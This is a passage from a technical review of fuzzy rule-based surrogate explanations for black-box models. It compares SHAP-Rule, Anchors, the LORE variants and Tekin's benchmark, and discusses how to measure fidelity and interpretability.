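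Here $q$ is the number of features in the rule, and $\mu_j(x_j)$ is the degree to which feature $j$ fits its label. Khalyasmaa and colleagues call this formula a weighted geometric mean, but the exponents in such a mean are proportional to the weights. If the exponents were the weights themselves, $\alpha$ would almost never fall below 0.5, because the best-fitting label normally has a degree of at least 0.5. The study's minimum $\alpha$ of 0.33 would then exclude almost no rules, but it excluded 12% to 18% of them.

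When the exponent is one minus the weight, a poor fit lowers the activation least on the most important feature. A degree of 0.3 multiplies the activation by $0.3^{0.1} = 0.89$ on a feature with a weight of 0.9, but by $0.3^{0.9} = 0.34$ on a feature with a weight of 0.1. For the diabetes patient, a glucose reading halfway between two labels would lower the activation from 1 to 0.75, while a body-mass index halfway between two labels would lower it to 0.54, although glucose has more than five times the weight.

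The formula also gives longer rules lower activations. If every label fits to degree 0.7, the four-condition rule for the transformer has an activation of 0.32, slightly below the minimum, while a two-condition rule from the study's data on faulty bearings would reach 0.67.

### Right on its own case by construction

SHAP-Rule copies the model's prediction into the rule, so the rule always agrees with the model on the case it was written for, and would do so even if its conditions were chosen at random. Testing the rule therefore requires comparing it with the model's predictions for other cases that satisfy the conditions.

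The two-input model from the section on choosing features illustrates the risk. In that model, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so the rule "if $x_1$ is high, then the output is 1" would always be right. But when both inputs are 1, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0, so all the weight goes to $x_2$. SHAP-Rule would produce "if $x_2$ is high, then the output is 1", with the highest possible activation, even though the model outputs 0 for the only other combination with $x_2 = 1$.

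*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) defines a "weak abductive explanation" as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Anchors relaxes this standard by searching for a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always repeats its prediction, at least 95% of the time in this study. Unlike SHAP-Rule, it therefore tests a rule on other inputs while building it.

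### Results against Anchors

Khalyasmaa and colleagues compared the two methods on bearings, transformers and diabetes patients, using random forests and XGBoost, which builds boosted tree ensembles. The published computational results for bearings and transformers are identical. Both list 14 features, which is the correct number for the transformers, but the bearings have only four. The bearing results are therefore probably a copying error, and the table leaves them out. Each cell gives the figure for SHAP-Rule first and Anchors second.

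| Measure | Transformers, forest | Transformers, XGBoost | Diabetes, forest | Diabetes, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per rule (ms) | 1.9 / 2,281 | 2.0 / 1,934 | 1.2 / 331 | 1.9 / 342 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.95 / 3.28 | 3.69 / 3.32 | 3.68 / 2.49 | 3.46 / 3.14 |
| Coverage | 0.819 / 0.904 | 0.883 / 0.904 | 0.883 / 0.924 | 0.880 / 0.909 |
| Median fidelity | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
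| Spread of fidelity | 0.164 / 0.066 | 0.158 / 0.039 | 0.166 / 0.030 | 0.186 / 0.097 |
| Consistency | 0.718 / 0.752 | 0.731 / 0.749 | 0.961 / 0.761 | 0.891 / 0.754 |

SHAP-Rule is roughly 180 to 1,200 times as fast. This speed depends partly on TreeSHAP, which efficiently computes SHAP values for tree ensembles, so it may not carry over to other types of model.

The coverage figures for Anchors and SHAP-Rule are not comparable. For Anchors, coverage is the share of test cases with a rule that reaches 95% precision. For SHAP-Rule, it is the share with an activation of at least 0.33, which measures how well the labels fit the case, not how the model treats similar cases. The gap of one to three percentage points that Khalyasmaa and colleagues describe holds only for XGBoost. With random forests, the gap is 8.5 points on the transformer data and 4.1 on the diabetes data.

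Fidelity is how often the model gives the rule's prediction on the test cases that fit the rule. A median of 1.0 means that at least half of the rules had no errors, but a rule that fits only its own case scores 1.0 automatically. This could be common for transformers, where four conditions with up to seven labels each allow up to 2,401 combinations and the test set has only 94 cases. The standard deviation is more informative, and it is about two to six times as large for SHAP-Rule as for Anchors. For example, if 85% of the rules were always right and the rest were right half the time, the median would be 1.0, the mean 0.925 and the standard deviation 0.18.

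To measure consistency, the study added a little noise to each case ten times and compared the wording of the new rules with the original. SHAP-Rule did better than Anchors on diabetes and slightly worse on transformers. The score counts changed characters rather than differences in meaning. Replacing "above" with "below" in the glucose condition of the diabetes rule reverses that condition but still gives a similarity of about 0.94. Listing the same conditions in a different order could lower the score much more.

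### Fitting a fuzzy model around the case

A local surrogate imitates the model only near one case. The best-known method is LIME, which draws random points around the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving nearby points more weight. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Local Surrogate Models for Black-Box Model Explanation*, keep this procedure but replace the linear formula with fuzzy rules. They group the weighted points by fuzzy clustering, then estimate the parameters of a rule for each group. They report high accuracy and better fidelity than LIME.

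Rules can fit a model better than a linear formula, as an invented example shows. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.2 at a body-mass index of 24 and rises steadily to 0.3 at both 20 and 28. A linear formula fitted to neighbours spread evenly around a patient at 24 is flat, as if body-mass index did not matter. Three rules with labels that peak at 20, 24 and 28 and outputs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 match the model exactly between 20 and 28. But clustering around each case separately can produce different groups for different patients, so the meaning of a word such as "high" can change from one patient to the next.

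*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which fits an ordinary decision tree instead. The paper argues that random sampling ignores how the model's predictions are distributed around the case, so LORE creates the neighbours with a genetic algorithm guided by the model. The branch that the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. Other branches provide counterfactual rules, which describe small changes that would change the prediction.

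*Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) replaced the genetic algorithm with a systematic search based on the fuzzy partitions. Its method, C-LORE-F, divides each feature's range into zones at the points where labels cross and where a label begins or stops applying fully. Each step moves one feature to the middle of the next or previous zone. In the paper's example, a value of 22 lies in the zone from 20 to 25, so its neighbours are 17.5 and 32.5.

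The search always continues from the neighbour closest to the original case, and it stops following a path when the model's prediction changes or the path reaches a maximum length. A second search starts from the nearest known case with a different prediction, so that the two searches provide examples on both sides of the boundary. The analyst can fix features such as sex and allow others, such as age, only to increase, so that no recommended change requires a patient to become younger.

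### Fuzzy trees and counterfactual rules

*Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) uses the same neighbours but fits a fuzzy decision tree. The tree starts with the feature that leaves the least doubt about the class and grows a branch for each of its labels. A branch ends when one class reaches a truth level of 0.9, or when no further feature reduces the doubt. Each branch becomes a rule. A rule's score for a case is its firing strength, computed with the minimum, multiplied by the truth level of its class. The tree predicts the class of the highest-scoring rule. The explanation includes up to three rules for that class, whereas an ordinary tree could provide only one.

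One example is a 61-year-old with diabetes who the model predicts is at high risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is 9. The label "more than 9" has a gradual edge, so a value of 9 fits it to degree 0.8. The rule "if HbA1c is more than 9, then high risk" scores 0.757.

The tree also has the rule "if HbA1c is 6 to 7 and microalbuminuria is normal, then low risk", where microalbuminuria is a measure of protein in the urine. This rule scores 0 for this patient because the HbA1c condition fails completely. To see what would happen if the condition held, Fuzzy-LORE replaces its degree $\mu$ with $1-\mu$, which changes it from 0 to 1. The score rises to 0.78, and the method keeps the rule because this exceeds 0.757. It then creates a counterfactual patient with an HbA1c of 6.5 and no other changes.

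Replacing $\mu$ with $1-\mu$ works well for a condition that fails completely, but it would raise a degree of 0.4 only to 0.6, whereas moving the value to the label's peak would raise it to 1. Changing the value first and then recalculating the score would be simpler.

The tests used 1,111 patients and a fuzzy random forest that a hospital in Reus, Spain, uses to assess retinopathy risk. The table gives the average agreement between each local tree and the forest.

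| Method | On the patient | On the neighbours | On the counterfactual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Guided-LORE (fixed search steps) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| C-LORE-F | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Fuzzy-LORE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Unlike a SHAP-Rule rule, a fitted tree can give a different prediction from the model for the case it explains, and LORE's trees did so for 5% of patients. The scores on neighbours are less informative because the trees were trained on them. The fuzzy tree helps most on the counterfactual patients, which are a harder test. The fuzzy tree's counterfactual patients were also closer to the real ones than C-LORE-F's, but the two methods tended to suggest very similar changes for the same patient.

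These results may not carry over to other models and data. Both the forest and the local trees are fuzzy and use the same labels, which a medical expert designed. In the 2021 tests on three data sets, including this one, C-LORE-F's trees agreed with fuzzy forests on only 58% of counterfactual cases. When the model was a single fuzzy tree, agreement was 41%, slightly below the original LORE's 45%.

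### Combining local rules

Rules for single predictions may not combine into a description of the whole model, because conditions that are sufficient for one case may not be sufficient for others. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which income alone may explain the decision on one loan application, while the decisions across all applicants depend on income and debt together.

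Rules written for separate cases can also contradict each other. Suppose one patient's rule is "if glucose is high, then diabetes" and another's is "if age is low and body-mass index is low, then no diabetes". A young, thin patient with high glucose satisfies both. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* calls this a negative overlap. It cannot occur between branches of one ordinary decision tree, because each case follows a single branch. Activation strength does not help choose between the two rules, because it does not measure how often either is right. Fuzzy-LORE's scores are also hard to compare between patients, because each tree is trained on its own set of neighbours.

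Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, merge local rules step by step into a global explanation. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, start from local importance scores instead. For each class, their method finds sets of features that are often important together, turns them into rules with sharp ranges, and selects a few that cover the cases. Because it treats each class separately, rules for different classes can apply to the same case. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) found that such conflicts can be substantial even when fidelity is very high. This is possible because fidelity depends only on the final answer, after the method has chosen between the rules.

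Aghaeipoor and colleagues also build a global rule base from local importance scores. When rules have identical conditions but different classes, they keep the one with the highest weight. With two classes, this weight is Nozaki and colleagues' grade of certainty (the difference between the classes' firing strengths divided by their sum), except that cases from rare classes count for more. If 90 patients are "no" and 10 are "yes", each "yes" patient counts nine times. A rule with a firing strength of 3 from "no" patients and 1 from "yes" patients then predicts "yes", with a weight of (9 − 3)/(9 + 3) = 0.5. This protects rare classes but can lower a surrogate's fidelity, since the rule predicts "yes" even though three quarters of its unweighted firing strength favours "no".

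When the black-box model is available, the analyst can settle many conflicts by running it on cases that satisfy both rules. If the model nearly always predicts diabetes for young, thin patients with high glucose, the analyst can restrict the "no diabetes" rule to patients whose glucose is not high. If its predictions for these patients vary, the rules need another feature or narrower labels.

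## Measuring how closely the rules match the model

Once the rules are finished, the analyst must measure how often they give the same answers as the black-box model. Published studies usually report one number for this. Its meaning depends on the measure used, how common each class is, and which cases the analyst tests.

### Four measures

For a classifier, the simplest measure is class agreement, the share of test cases for which the rules and the model predict the same class. It doesn't account for the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives one patient a 0.51 probability of diabetes and another 0.99, rules that predict "yes" for both agree with it fully.

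For numeric outputs, including probabilities, the usual measure is $R^2$, which also served for the ceiling on fidelity:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $g$ the rules' output. A score of 0 means that the rules do no better than always giving the model's average output. As *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out, the score is negative when a surrogate does worse than that average. Some studies report the squared correlation, $r^2$, which is more lenient. If the rules' outputs have the right average but rise and fall only half as much as the model's, $r^2$ is 1 but $R^2$ is 0.75.

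Per-class fidelity measures how many of the cases that the model assigns to a particular class also get that class from the rules. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. It lists per-class fidelity as a measure for data in which some classes are rare.

Rules that leave some cases without an answer need a measure that includes coverage. Multiplying fidelity by coverage gives the share of all cases where the rules give an answer that matches the model's. Rules that cover 40% of cases and match the model on 95% of those score 0.38. The product counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so these rules would score lower than a single rule that always predicts the most common class. A doctor might still prefer them, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

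### Why agreement needs a baseline

Suppose a model and a set of rules each predict "no" for 900 of 1,000 patients, and they agree on 930.

| | Rules predict "no" | Rules predict "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "no" | 865 | 35 |
| Model predicts "yes" | 35 | 65 |

An agreement of 93% sounds high, but the rules find only 65 of the 100 patients for whom the model predicts diabetes. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

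$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.93. Two predictors that each gave "no" to a random 90% of patients would agree on a fraction $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of them. Kappa is therefore 0.11/0.18, or 0.61. Kappa would be 0.86 with the same 93% agreement but two equally common classes.

A stricter baseline is the best constant answer. One rule that always predicts "no" matches this model on 90% of patients, so the full list removes only three of the ten percentage points of disagreement that this rule leaves. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns this comparison into a general score:

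$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreement between rules and model}}{\text{disagreement between baseline and model}}$$

Here the skill is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. $R^2$ already has this form, with the model's average output as the baseline. Class agreement has no built-in baseline, and the main comparison in Tekin's benchmark doesn't include one, even though most customers in its credit card data belong to one class.

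Two good predictors also agree because both are usually right. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates agreement between language models. In one test, they asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all the questions, but when they separated the questions by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. An analyst with a table of patients can likewise measure agreement separately for patients with and without diabetes.

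### Why accuracy cannot stand in for fidelity

Some studies report only the accuracy of the rules and the accuracy of the model, as the study of aircraft descents did. For two classes, these figures set limits on fidelity. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two accuracies and $r$ the share of cases that both predictors get right. Both are then wrong on $1 - a - b + r$ of the cases. With only two classes, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

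$$\text{agreement} = 1 - a - b + 2r$$

The overlap $r$ can't exceed the smaller accuracy, and it can't be less than $a + b - 1$ or 0, whichever is larger. This gives

$$|a+b-1| \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

With accuracies of 90.5% and 92.2%, the two predictors in the aircraft study could agree on between 82.7% and 98.3% of cases. If they made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 84.2%, near the bottom of that range.

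Fidelity and the model's accuracy also limit the surrogate's accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate and a surrogate matches it on 95% of cases, the surrogate's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. A faithful surrogate can therefore be more accurate than the model if it differs from the model only where the model is wrong.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example of a surrogate that closely matches a model but is much less accurate than the model. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched the network with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but against the actual costs the network scored 0.87 and the formula only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, so it was a better simple predictor of costs than the formula fitted to the network.

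This example is probably extreme. If all the scores come from the same cases, the gap of 0.11 between the two linear formulas is the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The network's entire error is only 0.13, so a simple linear correction would have removed most of it. Either the network was an unusually poor fit or the scores come from different sets of cases. The general point holds either way, because the definition of fidelity doesn't involve the actual costs.

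### Which cases to test on

The analyst must test the rules on cases that were not used to build them. Such cases are easier to find for a surrogate than for an ordinary classifier, because the analyst needs only their inputs and can use the model's predictions as the labels. A hospital can therefore test the rules on this month's patients without waiting to see who develops diabetes.

An average over the test cases can hide poor agreement near the boundary where the model's prediction changes from one class to the other. Suppose one case in ten lies near this boundary, and the rules match the model on 60% of those cases and 96% of the rest. Overall fidelity is then 92.4%. Most of the errors caused by misplaced labels occur near the boundary, and these are often the cases people question.

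Burger measured this effect with local surrogates. The black-box model was a neural network that separated two groups of points in a plane. Burger picked 50 locations where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each one, he fitted a logistic formula to the network's outputs at 3,000 random points nearby and tested it on 4,500 others. In the table, the error is the mean squared difference between the formula's and the network's probabilities, and the skill compares the formula with a constant probability.

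| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Most of the random points landed far from the explained one, where the network was easier to imitate. The overall skill of 0.74 is correct for the whole neighbourhood but is weak evidence of how well the formula matches the network at the point it was supposed to explain. Burger chose difficult points and used logistic formulas, so fuzzy rules might do better or worse. Reporting fidelity separately for cases close to the boundary would address the problem for both.

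Analysts can also invent test cases, because a model returns a prediction for any input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores local surrogates on 50,000 synthetic points. Using that many points leaves little sampling error, but the points may describe people who could not exist. When Burger added random noise to five numeric columns of census data, about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical limit, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative. Many people in the data have neither, so both columns start at zero. For these people, noise makes each column negative half the time, and at least one of the two is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between columns made no difference. Drawing whole records from similar people avoided the problem.

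Fidelity can also change when the population does. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes. In the highest tenth it was again about 0.65, even though the network had become much less accurate. The network's typical error on actual prices had risen from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate's predictions were closer to the actual prices than the network's.

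### Fuzzy rules against trees and Anchors

Tekin's benchmark compares fuzzy rules with the obvious alternatives on 13 data sets, 12 for classification and one for a numeric output. The data sets have 178 to 48,842 cases and 8 to 57 features. The black-box models were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks with two hidden layers, and support vector machines. Tekin divided each data set into three parts, then built the surrogates on two and tested them on the third, until each part had been used for testing once. The table gives averages over all 13 data sets, except for the fidelity of Anchors, which is averaged over only seven.

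| Method | Fidelity | Coverage | Fidelity × coverage | Rules or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.878 | 0.9996 | 0.878 | 176 |
| Decision tree | 0.890 | 1 | 0.890 | 17 |
| Anchors | 0.963 | 0.228 | 0.220 | 5 |

Fuzzy rules scored 0.889 and trees 0.900 on the 12 classification data sets. The difference was not statistically significant, but a small study can easily miss a real one. Tekin therefore also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out an average gap of five percentage points or more (p = 0.002).

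A margin of five percentage points is generous, however. The trees disagreed with the models on 10% of cases, so fuzzy rules that disagreed on nearly 15% would still have counted as equivalent. The fuzzy rules disagreed on only 11.1%, but this took about ten times as many rules as the trees had leaves. Any argument for using them therefore has to be based on readability rather than fidelity.

The high score for Anchors is not comparable with the other two methods' scores. Anchors produced valid rules on only seven of the 12 classification data sets, and its score counts only the cases that those rules matched, which are probably easier than average. A fair comparison would score all three methods on the same cases. Coverage was low partly because of how the test was designed. Each Anchors rule is built to explain a single prediction, so about five rules per data set can't cover many cases.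 Khalyasmaa and colleagues instead counted the test cases for which Anchors could produce a reliable rule, and reported coverage above 90%.

In the main comparison, Tekin chose each tree's maximum depth on validation data but left the fuzzy rules at their default settings, which gave the trees an advantage. In a second comparison, on five data sets, the fuzzy rules had the advantage. Tuned fuzzy rules scored 0.904 and untuned trees scored 0.893. Tekin describes this comparison as having matched tuning budgets in one place but calls the trees untuned in another. The default fuzzy rules also scored 0.893 on those data sets, so the two methods appear to tie when neither is tuned.

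Tekin also compared the method with four other fuzzy methods, using random forests as the black-box models. Tekin's rules averaged 0.902, ahead of a Wang-Mendel version with neural fine-tuning (0.886), a neuro-fuzzy system (0.823) and two others (0.728 and 0.668). Tekin had to program the four other methods from published descriptions, and at least one of the programs seems to be faulty. The lowest-scoring method agreed with the forest on only 28.5% of cases in a two-class bank marketing data set, so reversing every answer would have raised agreement to 71.5%. Tekin also suspects a programming fault. Without that data set, the lowest-scoring method would average about 0.70, still the lowest of the five.

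Tekin is the benchmark's only author and also designed the fuzzy method it tests. Tekin has published the code and results, so other researchers can check them.

### Why the rules failed on house prices

The fuzzy rules did much worse on a separate test with California house prices. They reached an $R^2$ of 0.422 against the black-box model's output, compared with 0.840 for a tree. Tekin says this is because the rules have only a few different consequents, each consequent is a fixed number, and the grid of labels is coarse.

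Each leaf of a tree also gives a fixed number, so fixed numbers can't be the whole explanation. The difference is that a tree places its cuts where the output changes, whereas Tekin's labels stay at percentiles of the data when the output is numeric.

An invented model shows how much this can reduce fidelity. Its one input is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its output is 0 up to an input of 0.8 and then rises steadily to 1. Three labels placed at the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles peak at about 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. Every input above 0.83 is fully "high", so a rule with a constant consequent gives the same output for all of them, although most of the model's variation lies there. Even with the best possible constants, averaging the rules by firing strength gives an $R^2$ of only 0.49. A tree with three leaves can put both cuts in the rising part and reach 0.95.

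Having few distinct consequents matters less, because three well-chosen values can reproduce 89% of the variance of an output spread evenly over its range, provided the rules assign them to the right cases.

Linear consequents, as in TSK rules, would address the problem directly. Tekin plans to add them but has not yet tested them, and for now recommends trees for models with numeric outputs. The weakness varies between data sets. On the benchmark's own numeric data set, about diabetes, the fuzzy rules scored 0.741, only three points below the trees.

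### Same predictions, different reasons

Rules can match the model on every test case and still use different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show this with two features that are always equal. The model predicts 1 if $x_2$ is at least 0, and the explanation predicts 1 if $x_1$ is at least 0. The explanation therefore has perfect fidelity, but it leaves out the feature the model uses.

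The two features match in every real case, so fidelity on real cases can't separate them. The analyst can separate them by shuffling the $x_1$ column, which creates unrealistic test cases where the features no longer match. If the values are symmetric around zero, agreement between the rules and the model then drops from 100% to about 50%.

Real tables seldom contain exact copies of a feature, but several correlated features together can replace it. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features. They built a classifier from readable rules that included race and gender, treated it as a black box, and searched for if-then explanations that left both out. One explanation had a fidelity of 97.3%. Another, which used earlier jail terms and missed court dates, had 98.2%. An explanation that could use all four features reached 98.9%, so leaving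 out race and gender lowered fidelity by less than two percentage points.

They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations. Only 9% of those who saw the actual rules said yes, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw the two explanations that left out race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the feature ranking dropped race, a fuzzy rule base could unintentionally mislead an auditor in the same way.

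The auditor can test for this directly by changing the race entry in every record, leaving the other entries alone, and counting how many of the model's predictions change. If many change and race appears in none of the rules, the rules omit something important, even if their fidelity is high.

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) reports two rules for breast cancer data that pick out almost the same patients, with an overlap of 0.987, where 1 means identical groups. Both rules use the largest perimeter and the most concave points of the cell nuclei, but one adds a measure of variation in radius and the other adds measures based on area and compactness. Radius and area are closely related, so a doctor might reasonably treat the rules as two versions of one finding. If the features were less closely related, choosing one rule over the other could change what the doctor believes about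 the disease.

Burger's last experiment shows that the apparent reasons for a prediction can easily change while fidelity stays the same. The black-box models were random forests trained on six features of the census data, and Burger fitted local linear surrogates for 250 people. Shuffling columns of the sample behind a surrogate changed its most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, but the error on nearby real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Some of this instability is sampling noise, since drawing a second sample in the original way also changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

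Separately trained models with almost equal performance also differ in this way. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes it as common. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for a stronger version in several networks trained to copy the same expert. They used formal verification to find networks that would take the same actions throughout a simulated task, and some of these still ranked the features differently.

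Their rankings measure how sensitive each network's output is to small changes in the inputs, so the rankings can differ even where no action would change. Chlenski and colleagues used a more concrete test. They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how each model's answer shifted. Across pairs of their 11 language models, the median $r^2$ was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Part of that gap comes from the inflated agreement described earlier, and the gap narrowed when they compared only questions with the same correct answer.

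### When a predictive match is enough

For some purposes, the rules don't need to use the same features as the model. Suppose a bank wants to know which kinds of applicant its model turns down. Rules that match the model on 95% of recent applications can show this for similar applicants, even if they use postcode where the model uses income. But they may fail if the bank asks how the model would treat an applicant whose income rose, or if it opens branches in a city where rich and poor people share the same postcodes.

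In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from a model's predictions alone. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using data from a trial with 19,435 patients. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a reversed risk factor or a subgroup whose predicted risk was too low. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could run calculations and obtain predictions but had no access to the models' internal workings.

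It wrote a formula for each model, and these formulas matched the models' log odds with an average $R^2$ of 0.976. It also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Access to predictions was therefore enough to detect these kinds of faults, including faults in how a model used a particular feature. But both auditors could choose their own inputs, which gave them more information than a fidelity score on existing patients provides.

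A high $R^2$ does not guarantee that a formula fully describes a model's flaws in subgroups. In the same study, a simpler formula had an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for all 32 models, even though it could describe most subgroup flaws only in part because it had 42 terms and allowed for only two interactions between features, both chosen in advance. Those flaws affected 6% to 13% of patients and were large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

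The language model's formulas were also unreliable as evidence about stroke itself. In the eight models without planted flaws, the language model found 601 unexpected relationships, such as an interaction between two symptoms. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships that Liu and Yang picked at random.

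## Whether people understand the rules, and what simplicity costs

Fuzzy rules like Tekin's are no more faithful than decision trees and far more numerous, so the main argument for them is that people can read them.

Researchers use "interpretability" for at least three properties: the rule base is small, its labels mean what readers take them to mean, and readers can predict its output for a new case. One property does not guarantee another. A single rule that always predicts "no diabetes" is as small and as predictable as possible, but a doctor learns nothing about glucose from it. A list of 500 rules with exact cut-offs is large, but a reader with enough time could work out any of its predictions. If the label "high" glucose starts at 140, two short rules that use it will mislead a doctor who assumes it starts at 126, a common threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

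### Measuring size and meaning

Measures of size count the rules, antecedents, features and labels, and sometimes the rules that fire for a typical case. The nine diabetes rules in the first section have 18 antecedents in total and use six labels, and at most four of the rules fire for any patient.

Semantic measures score the conditions for meaningful labels, such as coverage and distinguishability. For distinguishability, a common choice is to divide the area that two membership functions share by the area they cover together:

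$$S(A,B) = \frac{\int \min(\mu_A(x), \mu_B(x))\,dx}{\int \max(\mu_A(x), \mu_B(x))\,dx}$$

Identical labels score 1, and two neighbouring triangles of equal width that cross at 0.5 score 0.14. The two Gaussian labels that moved close together in the section on neuro-fuzzy systems, with peaks at 118 and 122, score 0.90. For a whole rule base, semantic measures also check for rules with nearly the same conditions but different classes.

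A program can compute all of these without consulting a reader, so they miss some serious misunderstandings. One of Tekin's examples is the rule "High chest pain type and High thalassemia predict heart disease". Chest pain type is a category, as the section on partitions explained, and so is the second feature, which the data set calls "thal" and records as normal, fixed defect or reversible defect. Those are results of a thallium heart scan, so the column almost certainly has nothing to do with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. A doctor could think the rule refers to the wrong disease even if its labels passed every formal test.

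To check what a label means in everyday use, an analyst has to ask people. *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2019) mentions interviews in which Balazs and Koczy had people define "hot" as a fuzzy set. An analyst could ask several doctors where "high" glucose begins and compare their answers with the label's crossing point.

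### Votes and paths

Someone reading a decision tree answers one question at a time until they reach a leaf, and can ignore the rest of the tree. In a weighted vote, the reader has to find every rule that fires, multiply its membership degrees, weight the result by the rule's confidence, and add up the totals for each class. In Tekin's rule bases, about 27 rules fire for a typical case, with an average of 3.6 antecedents each, or nearly 100 conditions in total.

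Voting can also violate ordinary logic, because adding a rule that looks redundant can change the prediction. Suppose a rule base has two rules with equal weights, "if glucose is medium then no" and "if glucose is high then yes". A patient has a glucose reading of 136, which is "medium" to degree 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.4, so the prediction is "no". A third rule with the same weight, "if glucose is high and body-mass index is high then yes", looks redundant because the second rule already covers everyone it applies to. But if the patient's body-mass index is fully "high", the third rule adds another 0.4 to the total for "yes", which then wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

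This can't happen in a tree, where splitting a leaf into two leaves with the same class changes no predictions. It also can't happen if the strongest rule decides alone. Tekin's method loses almost no fidelity that way, so using only the strongest rule is the better choice when people have to follow individual predictions.

### Counting mental chunks

Tekin supports the claim that fuzzy rules are readable by counting "chunks", the units that people can hold in short-term memory. A fuzzy rule has 3.6 chunks on average, compared with 8.6 for a path through a tree. Fuzzy rules stay within George Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two on all 12 classification data sets, while tree paths exceed it on five.

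Most of this gap comes from the counting method. A condition such as "age is low" counts as one chunk, and a condition with a numeric threshold counts as two. Tekin acknowledges that this is a working assumption, not an experimental result. If every condition counted once, the averages would be 3.6 and 4.3. Counting thresholds twice also puts a path with only five conditions over the limit. And to apply "age is low" to a real person, a reader also needs a number for where "low" ends.

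For someone who wants to read the whole surrogate, however, the tree is shorter. The average binary tree has 17.3 leaves and therefore about 16 splits, each with one threshold. The average fuzzy rule base has 176 rules with 3.6 antecedents each, or about 635 conditions. Many of these conditions repeat the same few labels, but the reader still has to go through the combinations.

Tekin's trees also look harder to read than they need to, because their thresholds are in standardised units. For example, "age ≤ −0.60" means at least 0.6 standard deviations below the mean age. Tekin counts it as an advantage of fuzzy rules that readers don't need to know about standardisation. But converting a threshold back to ordinary units takes only one multiplication and one addition. If the mean age is 34 and the standard deviation is 12, the condition becomes "age at most 26.8", which readers can understand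 without that knowledge. A fair test would compare how well people understand fuzzy labels and thresholds in ordinary units. Tekin leaves such a study to future work and describes the present evidence as indirect.

### Which explanations people prefer

Khalyasmaa and colleagues evaluated their SHAP-Rule method with ten specialists for each of three data sets, which covered bearings, power transformers and diabetes. Each specialist saw ten test cases with explanations in several formats, in random order, and rated from 1 to 7 how simple and quick to understand each explanation was.

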